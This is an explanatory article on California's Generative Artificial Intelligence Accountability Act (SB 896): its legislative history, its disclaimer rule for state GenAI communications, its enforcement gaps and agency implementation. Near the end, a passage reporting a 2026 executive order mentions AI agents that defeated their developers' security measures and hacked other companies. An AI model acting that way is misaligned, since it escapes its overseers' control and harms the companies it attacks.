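# California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act (SB 896, 2024)

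## Where did the law come from, and what was removed before it passed?

California's Senate Bill 896, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, governs how the state government uses generative AI. State Senator Bill Dodd, a Democrat, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2024. It writes into law parts of an executive order that Newsom had issued a year earlier. It also adds a requirement that state agencies tell people when they use generative AI to communicate with them about public services and benefits. The law places no duty on the companies that build AI.

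Generative AI (GenAI) produces text, images, audio or video resembling the data it learned from. A staff analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), contrasts GenAI with "predictive" AI. Netflix uses predictive AI to suggest shows based on its users' viewing habits, while ChatGPT uses GenAI to write a paragraph. Dodd's first draft of the bill set rules for both kinds, but the final law's duties concern only GenAI.

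An executive order is an instruction from the governor to the executive branch. It needs no vote, and a later governor can withdraw it. A statute needs a majority in each house of the Legislature and normally the governor's signature, and a new governor cannot cancel it alone. Several instructions in the order behind SB 896, the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), apply only to agencies "subject to my authority", which leaves out bodies that do not answer to the governor, such as the office of the separately elected Attorney General. Under its closing clause, the order also creates no right that a person could enforce in court against the state. After Newsom's term ends in January 2027, the next governor could end any requirement that rests on the order alone.

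### What the 2023 order told agencies to do

Newsom signed the order on 6 September 2023. Its first instruction required the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which leads the administration's GenAI work, and three other bodies to draft a report within 60 days. The report had to cover the most promising uses of GenAI in state government and the risks, especially where GenAI helps decide who gets essential goods and services.

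The second instruction, on security, required two centers inside the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to analyze by March 2024 how GenAI could threaten California's energy infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. They had to give Newsom a classified briefing and, where secrecy allowed, make public recommendations, including on how to keep AI systems "under effective human control". They also had to plan how to assess other critical infrastructure, such as water and communications systems, whose failure would endanger the public.

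Most of what remained dealt with buying and using GenAI. Newsom wanted guidelines on procurement, use and training by January 2024, guidelines on how a GenAI tool might affect vulnerable communities by July 2024, and revised contract terms by January 2025. Every agency under the governor had to name a senior manager and, within 60 days, report its high-risk uses of GenAI to the Department of Technology (CDT), which sets information technology policy for state agencies. CDT had to build "sandboxes", closed environments for trying out GenAI tools, and agencies had to consider pilot projects in them. Staff training was due by July 2024, and criteria for judging GenAI's effect on the state workforce by January 2025. Agency lawyers had to watch for rules administered by their agencies that might need to change because of GenAI.

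The procurement guidelines had to address notifying the public of GenAI-made material, but the order itself did not require any agency to give that notice.

### From introduction to signature

Dodd wanted to require disclosure, and had proposed doing so before. CalMatters' *SB 896* (2024), a page that collects the bill's versions, votes and committee analyses, summarizes Dodd's 2023 bill, SB 313. SB 313 would have required agencies to disclose when they used GenAI to communicate with a person and to offer contact with a human instead. It would also have created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence. The bill died on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where the committee sets costly bills aside and later decides many of them at once.

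Dodd introduced SB 896 on 3 January 2024. The bill copied most of the governor's order and added the disclosure duty, but it did not create a new office. Senate staff traced the duty to the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding guide that said people should know when an automated system is in use and, where appropriate, be able to turn to a human.

The first draft covered automated decision systems as well as GenAI. It defined these as software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a human decision. Agencies would have had to evaluate any such system for risk before adopting it. If the system was high-risk, such as one affecting access to housing, credit or health care, the agency's director or a designee would have had to approve it before adoption, and the agency would have had to keep monitoring it.

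Dodd's office consistently argued that California should use AI to improve public services, but "with an eye towards fairness, transparency, privacy, and accountability", and without giving up its lead in innovation. It called the bill "a first step". In an April statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the office warned more specifically that AI can reflect and amplify human biases.

The Legislature amended the bill five times:

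- **10 April.** The Senate Governmental Organization Committee, which Dodd chaired, added a definition of AI and dropped a clause, its deadline still blank, that would have made every agency consider pilot projects.
- **16 May.** The rules on automated decision systems came out. Senate Appropriations staff listed the deletion under "Author Amendments", so it came in Dodd's name, but they recorded no reason for it.
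- **4 June.** Dodd put the word "Generative" into the title, which now matched what was left.
- **3 July.** The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stronger. It gave a role to the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's consumer privacy regulator, and spelled out how the disclaimer should work in letters, chatbots, audio and video. The disclaimer wording closely followed AB 3030, another bill of that year, on GenAI messages to patients.
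- **19 August.** The Assembly took out most of what Dodd had copied from the order.

Nobody voted against the bill at any stage. The Senate passed it 38–0 on 24 May and the Assembly 76–0 on 26 August. Two days later the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes, 39–0. These votes are poor evidence of what members thought about the deletions, because the Senate took the last vote on a special consent calendar, a list of uncontested bills.

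The bill drew little outside interest. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard it on 2 July, two advocacy groups, Oakland Privacy and Secure Justice, had registered support and no one had registered opposition. The same was true in late August. The groups' letters fit earlier versions of the bill better than the final one. The Senate's final floor analysis quotes Oakland Privacy praising a requirement that GovOps and two other bodies write a report for the Legislature, but that requirement was no longer in the August text. Secure Justice wrote in the spring that efforts like SB 896 would mitigate, "if not outright eliminate", many known concerns about AI. In the letter quoted in the July analysis, it wrote instead that such efforts would "guide agencies working to address concerns".

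### What the August amendments took out

The table compares the 3 July version, as CalMatters reproduces it, with the text both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024).

| Subject | Version of 3 July 2024 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks report | GovOps, CDT, the Office of Data and Innovation and the Privacy Protection Agency produce it, cover a set list of topics and keep it up to date | CDT, under the guidance of three other bodies, updates the report that the 2023 order had already called for |
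| Threats to infrastructure | Cal OES and its two security centers analyze energy infrastructure every two years and plan how to assess other kinds; the governor and the Legislature both get the analysis | Cal OES analyzes all critical infrastructure "as appropriate"; the governor gets the analysis and the Legislature a yearly high-level summary |
| Guidelines on procurement, use and training | Five bodies write and revise them, drawing on the White House Blueprint and a federal framework for managing AI risk | Gone |
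| Guidelines on vulnerable communities | Four bodies write them, to inform whether and how an agency deploys a tool | Gone |
| State contract terms | Three bodies update them in line with both sets of guidelines | Gone |
| Inventory of high-risk uses | Each agency reports its uses to CDT within 60 days of a request | Gone |
| Test environments and pilots | GovOps and CDT maintain them and measure effects, including job displacement | Gone |
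| Staff training and workforce criteria | GovOps, CDT and the Privacy Protection Agency offer training; GovOps sets the criteria | Gone |
| Privacy Protection Agency | Shares in the report, the guidelines and the training | No role |
| Considering GenAI purchases; review by agency lawyers | Every agency | Every agency |
| Disclaimer and human contact | All direct GenAI communication with a person | Only communication about government services and benefits |

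One change broadened the law. The July version required an analysis of energy infrastructure and only a plan for other critical infrastructure. The final law requires an analysis of all critical infrastructure, but "as appropriate" rather than "every two years".

Most of the deleted duties were already in Newsom's 2023 order and stayed there, so the agencies still had to write the guidelines, run the test environments and train staff. Without a statute, however, a future governor could cancel those duties. The Privacy Protection Agency's role was never in the order, so it disappeared when the Assembly struck it from the bill. AB 302 of 2023 partly covers the deleted inventory by requiring CDT to list the state's high-risk automated decision systems and report on them to two legislative committees each year. That requirement expires on 1 January 2029, and its definition centers on scores,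 classifications and recommendations, so it may miss uses of GenAI that the deleted inventory would have caught.

The surviving report duty also depends on the executive order. The July version of the bill created the report itself and specified its contents. The final law instead defines it as the report "required by Executive Order No. N-12-23". If a governor withdrew the order, CDT would presumably still have to update the existing report, but the law doesn't make this clear.

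### Why the Assembly made the cuts

No written analysis of the bill gives a reason for the cuts. The Senate's floor analysis notes only that the Assembly had "significantly narrowed the bill" by removing requirements taken from the order. Cost is the most likely explanation for most of the cuts, and the timing is consistent with that. The Assembly Appropriations Committee published its cost estimates on 7 August and put the bill on its suspense file the same day. On 15 August it released the bill with amendments, which were added to the text on 19 August.

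The cost estimates were large for a bill that mostly repeated existing instructions. CDT expected to spend about $2.7 million in the first year, more than half of it on outside consultants, because private employers often pay GenAI specialists two or three times a state salary. After that, it wanted 14 more staff at $3.4 million a year and another $500,000 a year for what it called talent practices. The Office of Data and Innovation, which helps departments improve their services, asked for 10 permanent positions at about $1.74 million a year. The Privacy Protection Agency estimated its costs at $710,000 a year. Together, the three bodies would have cost about $6.35 million a year after the first year. The Air Resources Board, one of more than 200 state bodies the bill might affect, reported first-year costs of $2.5 million. Committee staff thought the statewide total could reach tens of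 millions of dollars a year or more, and noted that the General Fund faced a structural deficit in the tens of billions over the next several years.

Agencies probably asked for so much money to do what the order already required because a statute would have made the work permanent. The Office of Data and Innovation, for example, had carried out the order by temporarily moving employees from other work, and it planned to replace them with permanent hires if the bill passed. After the August cuts, staff no longer gave dollar figures and called the remaining costs unknown but potentially significant.

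Cost does not explain every edit, though, because the Assembly also rewrote the bill's findings, the opening statements of principle that bind nobody and cost nothing. It changed the public's right to a "clear and conspicuous" identification of GenAI into a right to an "accessible" one. It also deleted three sentences about the private sector: a hope that the state's example would encourage private companies to adopt similar safeguards, an appeal to state regulators to clarify what checks the businesses they oversee should make on GenAI services bought from others, and a call for the Privacy Protection Agency to issue rules on automated decisions. The reason was evidently not the budget, but the written record does not show who wanted these sentences removed or why.

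## What does the law require, and of whom?

The act that remained after the August cuts consists of four sections of the Government Code, 11549.63 to 11549.66, in force since 1 January 2025. The first lists findings, the second defines terms, the third assigns studies and other background work, and the fourth contains the disclaimer rule. Together they take up less than three pages in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024). Counsel Stack's *California § 11549.66* (2026), a later edition of the code, lists only the 2024 act as the source of the disclaimer section, so the Legislature had not amended it by then.

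### Findings and definitions

The findings in section 11549.63 are not binding, though a court might consult them to interpret an unclear duty. They use words such as "recognizes", "affirms" and "should", while the later sections impose duties using "shall", which the Government Code treats as mandatory.

The Legislature makes eight broad findings in the act. It declares that the use of AI must follow principles of fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and that nobody should suffer discrimination in the design or use of an AI system. It also finds that GenAI can amplify biases in its training data, and that its rapid spread makes guardrails necessary against misuse, from disinformation to bioterrorism. It says agencies should use their existing powers to protect consumers, patients, passengers and students, consider making new rules, and clarify whether their current rules apply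 to GenAI "or other automated decisionmaking systems". The act's duties, however, cover automated decisionmaking systems only if they are also GenAI.

In one of the act's findings, the Legislature declares that the public "has the right to know" when it is interacting with GenAI that the state is using. The disclaimer rule, however, covers only communication about government services and benefits. The act has no rule requiring disclosure when a state agency sends someone a GenAI message on another subject.

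Section 11549.64 defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". This covers almost any machine learning, including predictive models. GenAI is the narrower class of AI systems that "can generate derived synthetic content", such as text or video, that "emulates the structure and characteristics of the system's training data". The word "can" makes the definition depend on what a system is able to do, so a large language model counts as GenAI even when an agency uses it only to sort incoming mail.

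A "person" means a human being, so a message addressed to a company presumably needs no disclaimer. The chapter doesn't define "state agency", but a general definition elsewhere in the same title of the code applies. That definition, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025), covers every state office, officer, department, division, bureau, board and commission. It excludes the California State University unless a section names the university, which SB 896 does not. It also covers separately elected officers such as the Attorney General, to whom several of the 2023 order's instructions could not apply.

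### Studies, purchases and legal reviews

Section 11549.65 begins by requiring CDT to update the report on GenAI's benefits and risks "as needed, to respond to significant developments", with guidance from GovOps, the Office of Data and Innovation and the Department of Human Resources. CDT decides which developments are significant. The law sets no minimum interval between updates and does not require CDT to publish them. CDT must also consult academics, industry experts and state employees' representatives, but only "as appropriate". The 2023 order also listed civil society, which the statute omits.

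Cal OES must, "as appropriate", analyze the threats that the use of GenAI poses to California's critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. It must give the governor the analysis, with recommendations "if appropriate", and send the Legislature a high-level summary every year.

These qualifiers are hard to reconcile. On one reading, "as appropriate" lets Cal OES decide whether to do an analysis at all. But the yearly summary requirement suggests otherwise, since Cal OES cannot summarize an analysis that does not exist. Cal OES probably must do the analysis but can choose its timing and depth. Even then, nothing in the text stops it from summarizing the same analysis several years in a row. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2412* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, describes the infrastructure study as one that Cal OES must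 update "as needed to address significant developments", but that is roughly the wording for CDT's report.

This part of the law requires only Cal OES to analyze risks, and it covers threats from anyone's use of GenAI. Those threats include a foreign hacker using GenAI to write malware that attacks a water utility, and failures of a power company's own GenAI tool. The provision does not require other agencies that use GenAI to analyze the risks of their own tools. Dodd's first draft did require agencies to evaluate automated decision systems before adopting them, which may be one reason people misread the final law. In his signing message, which appears in the California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 896 (Dodd, Bill), Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), Newsom called the provision "direction to CalOES" and told the agency to assess water systems in the coming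 year and communications soon after. The statute does not set that schedule, so a later governor could change it.

The State of California's *Executive order* (2023) required more from this analysis than the statute does. Its recommendations had to cover how to test and monitor AI systems regularly for unintended behavior and how to keep them under effective human control. SB 896 mentions none of this. Under the statute, the recommendations need only reflect changes in AI technology, its applications and risk management, and they may propose action by private companies, by the administration or jointly with the Legislature. The statute also omits environmental emergencies from the threats it names and does not require public recommendations. The order's instructions still stand, but if a governor withdrew them, Cal OES could meet its statutory duty without addressing human control.

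The section's remaining two duties apply to every state agency, and both require agencies only to "consider" something. Agencies must consider where buying or using GenAI could make government more efficient, effective, accessible and equitable, in line with the administration's purchasing policies. An agency that considers this and decides against it has complied, and it need not keep a record. The duty also favors adoption, because it requires agencies to look for opportunities but not for harms. Any check on harm has to come from the purchasing policies, which the administration can rewrite without a vote.

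Agency lawyers must consider how GenAI might affect the regulations their agency administers, and recommend updates "if appropriate". The final law omits the order's instruction to "periodically evaluate" the question and the July bill's requirement that recommendations go to GovOps. The lawyers' duty is still the only one in SB 896 that might eventually affect private companies. If a lawyer at a licensing board concluded that its rules needed to cover GenAI, and the board agreed, the businesses it licenses would have to follow the new rules, though that obligation would come from the board's own powers, not from SB 896.

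### The disclaimer rule

Section 11549.66 applies when a state agency uses GenAI to "directly communicate with a person regarding government services and benefits". The agency must then include a disclaimer that GenAI generated the communication. Its placement depends on the medium:

- In letters, emails and other occasional messages, it appears prominently at the start.
- In chatbots and other continuous online exchanges, it stays prominently on display throughout.
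- In audio, the agency gives it verbally at the start and again at the end.
- In video, it stays prominently on display throughout.

The law does not specify the notice's wording, type size or language, or define "prominently". These omissions could matter in practice. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 2412* (2026) quotes a complaint by the advocacy group Oakland Privacy about AI notices that are "obscure, hidden, unclear or bulk in nature".

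The communication must also include information on how to contact a human employee of the agency, or a link to a website with that information. The July version required "clear instructions". The final text does not require the employee to respond within a set time or to have the power to correct a mistake. It also does not give recipients a right to skip the GenAI tool and deal with a human from the start.

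The July amendments added most of this wording. Before then, the bill covered only communication online or by telephone, which left out paper letters, and it let an agency put the contact instructions on its website instead of in the message. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted at the time that the new language closely follows AB 3030, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon's health care bill.

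Newsom signed AB 3030 the day before SB 896. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities to label GenAI messages about a patient's health, and its rules for the four media match SB 896's nearly word for word. Unlike SB 896, it waives the disclaimer for messages that a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed, and it has an enforcement clause that specifies who enforces the law.

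The August amendments added the limit to "government services and benefits." According to the Assembly privacy committee's 2026 analysis, the current rule does not cover social media posts, press releases, public health messaging or general information. AB 2412, a bill by Assemblymember Tri Ta, would have extended the disclaimer to all of these. Assembly Appropriations staff thought agencies could probably absorb the cost, largely by changing settings in existing systems (CalMatters, *AB 2412*, 2026). If so, cost is a weak explanation for this limit, though it may explain the other August cuts.

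The law also does not define which messages fall within this limit. A message about renewing a driver's license surely concerns a government service, and a letter demanding repayment of unemployment benefits concerns benefits. A notice of a tax audit or a pollution fine is harder to classify, and an agency could argue that such a notice needs no disclaimer.

### Six invented cases

The rule applies, for example, when a state department uses a chatbot built on a large language model to answer questions about unemployment claims. The disclaimer must stay on the screen for the whole conversation, and the chatbot must give the contact information or a link to it. The department would not need a disclaimer for an older chatbot that only picks from answers written by staff, because that system doesn't generate content.

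The law applies almost as clearly to a voice agent that answers calls about disability benefits. If GenAI composes what the caller hears, the agent must say so at the beginning and end of the call. The details are awkward because a caller may hang up before the second notice, and the law would apparently let the agent read out a web address instead of a phone number for reaching a person. The law is less clear when an employee writes the script and GenAI supplies only the voice. Its definition of GenAI includes systems that produce audio, so the spoken message arguably counts as GenAI output.

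Suppose next that a department uses a predictive model, which produces no text or images, to score benefit claims for likely fraud. The rule does not apply, even if a high score delays someone's payment, because the score is not GenAI output and the department is not communicating with anyone by calculating it. If the department then uses GenAI to write the letter announcing the delay, the letter needs a disclaimer. But the disclaimer covers only the letter's authorship, and the claimant might never learn about the score. This is the most serious gap in the rule, because the score matters far more to a claimant than who drafted the letter. The separate state inventory of high-risk automated decision systems may list such a tool, but listing it does not notify the people it affects.

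The rule almost certainly doesn't cover an internal memo to staff about a benefits program, even if GenAI wrote it. Read strictly, "person" could include a colleague, but the finding behind the rule concerns the public's right to know, and it would make little sense to tell employees how to contact a human employee of their own department.

SB 896 places no duty on a county office that uses GenAI to write to food aid applicants, because a county is not a state agency. This exclusion is large in practice because counties run much of California's welfare system, so many people who apply for state-supervised benefits deal mainly with county staff. If the state itself operated the chatbot that county applicants used, the rule would apply to the state. The text does not make clear whether the rule applies when a county sends its own letters through a GenAI system that the state provides.

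The law is hardest to apply when a state employee asks GenAI to draft a reply to someone's question about benefits, rewrites the draft and sends it. This is also likely to be the most common case. The reply might need a disclaimer, because the Legislature exempted human-reviewed messages from AB 3030 in the same session but put no such exemption in SB 896, and courts often treat a contrast like that as deliberate. But the rule concerns agencies that use GenAI "to directly communicate", and the disclaimer must indicate that GenAI generated the message, which could be false after a thorough rewrite.

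Legislators have been inconsistent about whether using GenAI to help with drafting requires disclosure. In April 2026 the Assembly privacy committee's staff described AB 2412 as requiring disclosure on public-facing media that used GenAI "in the drafting". A June amendment defined direct communication as the use of GenAI "instead of a natural person" and expressly excluded help with drafting. The Assembly had passed an earlier version 73–0, but Ta cancelled the bill's Senate hearing on 26 June, the last action CalMatters lists. Under the most defensible reading of the current law, a communication still needs a disclaimer after a quick check by an employee, but not after a real rewrite. The statute does not define the line between the two, so a cautious agency would label both.

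### Who can enforce it

SB 896 sets no penalty, names no enforcer and gives nobody an express right to sue. No agency has to report whether it is complying with the disclaimer rule. AB 3030, by contrast, places health facilities and clinics under the enforcement rules that already govern their licenses, and doctors under the state medical boards.

A resident who suspects that an agency is sending unlabeled GenAI messages can complain to the agency or request its records. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) summarizes the California Public Records Act as generally giving an agency 10 days to determine whether a request covers records it must disclose. The agency may take longer to provide the records. A request could produce contracts for GenAI tools or the templates an agency uses for its letters.

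The resident could also ask a court for a writ of mandate, an order that makes a public body perform a legal duty. The 2023 order had a clause saying it created no enforceable rights, but SB 896 has none, so the act does not rule out such a case. California courts grant these writs most readily when the duty is clear and leaves the agency little discretion. That describes the disclaimer rule, at least for an unlabeled chatbot, and the yearly summary from Cal OES, although a resident might struggle to show a personal stake in a document meant for the Legislature. The duties to "consider" something, or to act "as needed", would be very hard to enforce this way.

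Legislators have stronger tools. They can call CDT and Cal OES to hearings, ask for a missing summary and attach conditions to the budget. For example, the 2024 budget required GovOps to meet legislative staff every month to discuss its work under the 2023 order, but only for the 2024–25 fiscal year. The Legislature could also amend SB 896 to add an enforcer, though no version of AB 2412 proposed one.

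## What have state agencies done under it?

The California Department of Technology (CDT) turned the act's disclaimer rule into instructions for agencies in Technology Letter 25-01, *Information Technology (IT) Policies for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*. The letter took effect on 20 February 2025, seven weeks after the act, and announced 13 GenAI policies in section 4986 of the State Administrative Manual, the rulebook for state agencies. It cites SB 896 alongside the 2023 order and two other 2024 laws, so only some of the policies come from the act. The letter also lists "risk assessments" among SB 896's requirements without explaining that the act requires only Cal OES to analyze risks.

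### The disclaimer in practice

The disclosure policy in section 4986.10 of the State of California's manual is broader than the statute. It covers content that GenAI "created or substantially altered", while the statute mentions only communication that GenAI generated. Under the policy, an employee who writes a letter about benefits and then has a GenAI tool rework it must label the result. The manual also requires a way to opt out of GenAI and "speak to a real person", which SB 896 does not.

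The manual offers a sample disclaimer in which an agency names the medium, such as text or video, and states that it "has been generated, in whole or in part, using artificial intelligence". The words "in part" keep the notice true however much an employee rewrites a GenAI draft. The manual does not define "substantially" or explain whether a thorough human rewrite ends the duty to include a disclaimer.

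The policy's scope is also unclear. One sentence requires a disclosure on "all content" that GenAI created or substantially altered, while the next requires a disclaimer and contact details on content provided "for government services". Read literally, the first sentence covers an agency's press releases and social media posts. If CDT meant that, its policy already required much of what AB 2412 tried to put into statute a year later.

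The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, which runs the state's prisons, chose a narrower reading. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires disclosure only when the department communicates directly with a person about government services and benefits, as in the statute, but keeps the manual's phrase "substantially altered". People who use a GenAI-based service must have an alternative without GenAI "where appropriate". The policy goes beyond both the statute and the manual's disclosure policy by requiring access to human review and a remedy for anyone who contests an outcome that GenAI helped produce.

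These documents show what agencies have to do, but not whether their chatbots display the notice. An agency buying GenAI must certify that it complies with state technology policies, on a form that CDT updated in February 2025 to include GenAI. Nobody outside the agency has to test that claim. Identifying the chatbots that need a notice also takes some work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill on AI in critical infrastructure, mentions Service Advisor, an AI assistant on the Department of Motor Vehicles' website. The analysis does not explain whether the assistant writes its own answers, in which case the rule would apply, or only picks from answers that staff prepared.

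### Rules that SB 896 does not require

The manual also contains several practices the Assembly had cut from the bill in August 2024. The table lists four of them, with the main authority the manual cites for each.

| Practice | What agencies must do | Authority cited |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List high-risk uses of GenAI and send the list to CDT on request | The 2023 order |
| Test environments | Try out new GenAI tools in a sandbox approved by CDT, using only public data | The 2023 order and CDT's cloud computing rules |
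| Training | Make sure staff complete the GenAI training their jobs require | The 2023 order and one of SB 896's nonbinding findings |
| Risk assessment | Rate a tool's risk before awarding a contract and send the rating to CDT | SB 896's duty to consider GenAI purchases, and state purchasing rules |

SB 896 requires none of the four, and some are older than the act. The California Department of Technology (CDT) released its first GenAI risk form in January 2024. Two months later it issued instructions under the 2023 order on inventories, purchasing and risk assessment, according to CDT's *Technology Letters*, its list of policy announcements.

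The administration can change all of these rules without a vote. The California Department of General Services' *February 2026 Revision Summary* (2026) records one small change already made, in which CDT clarified the phrase "commercially available" in the section on acceptable use. A later administration could delete the sandbox requirement the same way. Withdrawing the 2023 order would probably not remove the requirement, because CDT has its own statutory authority over state technology policy and the manual would remain in effect until someone rewrote it.

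The manual's acceptable-use section has some of its strictest rules. Staff may not enter confidential state data into commercially available GenAI tools or pass off GenAI content as their own. A person must also verify any GenAI output that an agency uses to make decisions. This requirement comes closer to safeguarding benefit claimants than anything in SB 896, but it binds only agencies under the governor's direct authority. The disclosure policy and the risk assessment apply more widely, including to offices headed by separately elected officials.

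To carry out the act's duty to consider where GenAI could improve government, the manual repeats it almost word for word. It also requires agencies to include a clause in technology contracts that makes suppliers tell the state if they will deliver GenAI, or use it for work that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the contract. Section 4986 contains no instructions on the act's other general duty, which requires agency lawyers to consider whether GenAI calls for changes to regulations. It is unclear whether any agency has changed a regulation as a result of that duty.

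### How the risk form works

The risk assessment is the main check on a GenAI tool before the state uses it. An agency's chief information officer fills in the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (SIMM 5305-F, 2025) for purchases, renewals, tools built in-house, and free chatbots if staff enter state data into them.

The officer rates the tool low, moderate or high on three things: the harm a security breach could do, the type of data involved and how the tool will be used. The highest of the three becomes the overall rating. In the form's example, a tool rated low for breach harm and moderate for use is rated high overall because it processes confidential data.

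A tool rates low if it handles no personal or confidential information and either plays no part in decisions or supports them with output that a qualified expert has checked against the original source. Examples include spam filters, grammar checkers and translation tools. Tools rated moderate include chatbots, customer service tools and programs that write code. A tool rates high if it processes personal or confidential data, or if it informs safety decisions, such as how to treat drinking water or how much weight a bridge can carry.

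Because the highest rating applies, most tools that assess eligibility for housing or income assistance should end up rated high. The form lists such assessments among its moderate examples, but an agency can hardly assess a real applicant without personal information, which brings a high rating. Similarly, a chatbot that explains the rules for unemployment benefits would rate moderate, while one that looks up a caller's claim would rate high.

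An agency can normally go ahead with a tool rated low risk after sending CDT the form. If the rating is moderate or high, the agency must consult CDT before awarding the contract and complete a second part of the form. That part lists minimum safeguards, including human checks on accuracy and a way to keep the service running at the same level if the tool fails. The agency must also explain how the tool will notify users that they are dealing with GenAI, how someone can correct or appeal an error, and whether the output decides access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice. The high-risk rules in Dodd's first draft addressed a concern similar to that last question.

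The agency must consult CDT, but the manual does not clearly give CDT a veto over the purchase. However, the form states that a tool must meet all the safeguards, and technology projects go through a separate approval process. The public can't easily check how well this works, because completed forms are confidential and may be exempt from the state's public records law, but since August 2025 an agency's labor relations officer has had to review a copy.

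### What agencies have declared

The manual requires agencies to keep an inventory of high-risk GenAI, and Technology Letter 25-01 says the inventory is for "annual reporting to the State legislature". But the manual requires agencies to send the inventory to CDT only on request, and it cites no law requiring CDT to forward it to the Legislature. CDT may have been thinking of the separate inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, which goes to the Legislature every year. It is unclear whether legislators have ever received the GenAI inventory.

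CDT surveyed 204 state bodies for its inventory of automated decision systems. All 198 that replied reported using no high-risk systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which cited reporting by CalMatters. The survey defined a high-risk system as one that assists or replaces human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions on access to housing or health care. Committee staff found the result "difficult to reconcile" with the growing use of AI in state government.

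The staff's doubts seem reasonable. A tool can fall within the definition just by assisting a decision, and it is hard to believe that none of the 198 bodies had one. The survey did not cover GenAI specifically, so it does not show that agencies had no high-risk GenAI. But both inventories rely on agencies to classify their own tools, and a department that calls a scoring system low-risk in one may well do so in the other.

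### Threats to critical infrastructure

Cal OES began studying energy infrastructure before SB 896 became law. In his signing message, Newsom (2024) wrote that Cal OES had been working with "frontier model companies", the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, to analyze the risks. It had also brought power companies together to share information about threats and security strategies. Newsom did not name the companies or report any findings, which is unsurprising because the 2023 order called for a classified briefing.

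The results of the water and communications assessments that Newsom ordered in the same message do not appear to be public. The state started a related program in August 2026, after a coordinated cyberattack disrupted water utilities in several states. SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026) reports that the program will use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to attacks. It is based in Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and every state agency must appoint an AI cybersecurity officer. Cal OES's earlier analysis may have informed these plans, but the Governor of California's announcement (2026) describes them as building on Newsom's executive orders of 2023 and 2026.

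By December 2026, Cal OES should have sent the Legislature at least one of the yearly summaries that SB 896 requires, but it is unclear whether it has. In July 2025, the Assembly privacy committee's staff described this duty and surveyed how the state uses AI in energy, transportation, communications and other sectors. They relied on agency websites, company pages and news reports, and cited no summary from Cal OES. This is only weak evidence that none existed, because the first summary may not yet have been due or may have gone to other legislators.

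The state keeps an online register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. One entry, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, concerns a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. It lists the responsible agency, the legal authority and the due date of 1 January 2027, with space for a filing date and a link. A similar entry for Cal OES would let anyone check whether that agency had met one of the few duties in SB 896 that recur on a fixed schedule.

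Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025 to go beyond studying threats. The bill at first only declared an intent to bar AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. By July 2025, it would have required human oversight of the state's own systems. A state agency that used AI to run or control access to infrastructure would have had to ensure that a person monitored the system in real time and approved each action in advance. If prior approval would substantially disrupt the system, the agency could have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead. The agency would also have had to assess the system every year and send CDT a summary.

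An earlier version would have required reports of accidents and other harm involving AI in infrastructure, with deadlines as short as four hours. Industry groups led by TechNet objected that the reports could expose trade secrets and attract hackers. McNerney agreed to remove the requirement, which seems to have resolved their main objection.

The Senate passed SB 833 by a vote of 37–0 in June 2025, and the Assembly privacy committee approved it 15–0 in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833*. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file. The committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*, and it died when the two-year session ended. SB 896 still requires the state to analyze GenAI's threats to infrastructure, but neither it nor SB 833 created a legal requirement that a human approve what an AI system does there.

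### The benefits and risks report

SB 896 requires CDT to update the administration's November 2023 report on GenAI's benefits and risks in response to "significant developments". The August 2025 edition of CDT's risk form still links to the 2023 version, which suggests that CDT had not updated the report by then, though the link may simply be out of date. It is unclear whether CDT has updated the report since.

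The governor has described several developments that could call for an update. In March 2026, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) referred to the "rapid development and adoption of GenAI" since 2023 and to new risks, including mass surveillance and the manipulation of information. Six months later, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) described apparent attempts to use AI products to create bioweapons, and AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies. These developments seem clearly significant, though the act leaves that judgment to CDT.

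### The 2026 order on buying AI

Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026 to change how the state buys and uses AI. Like the 2023 order, it creates no enforceable rights, and a later governor could withdraw it. Most of its tasks were due within 120 days, by 28 July.

The part that matters most to AI companies concerns state contracts. CDT and the Department of General Services, which oversees state purchasing, had to recommend certifications in which suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. GovOps had to recommend ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) explains that Newsom would then decide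 whether and how to use these recommendations.

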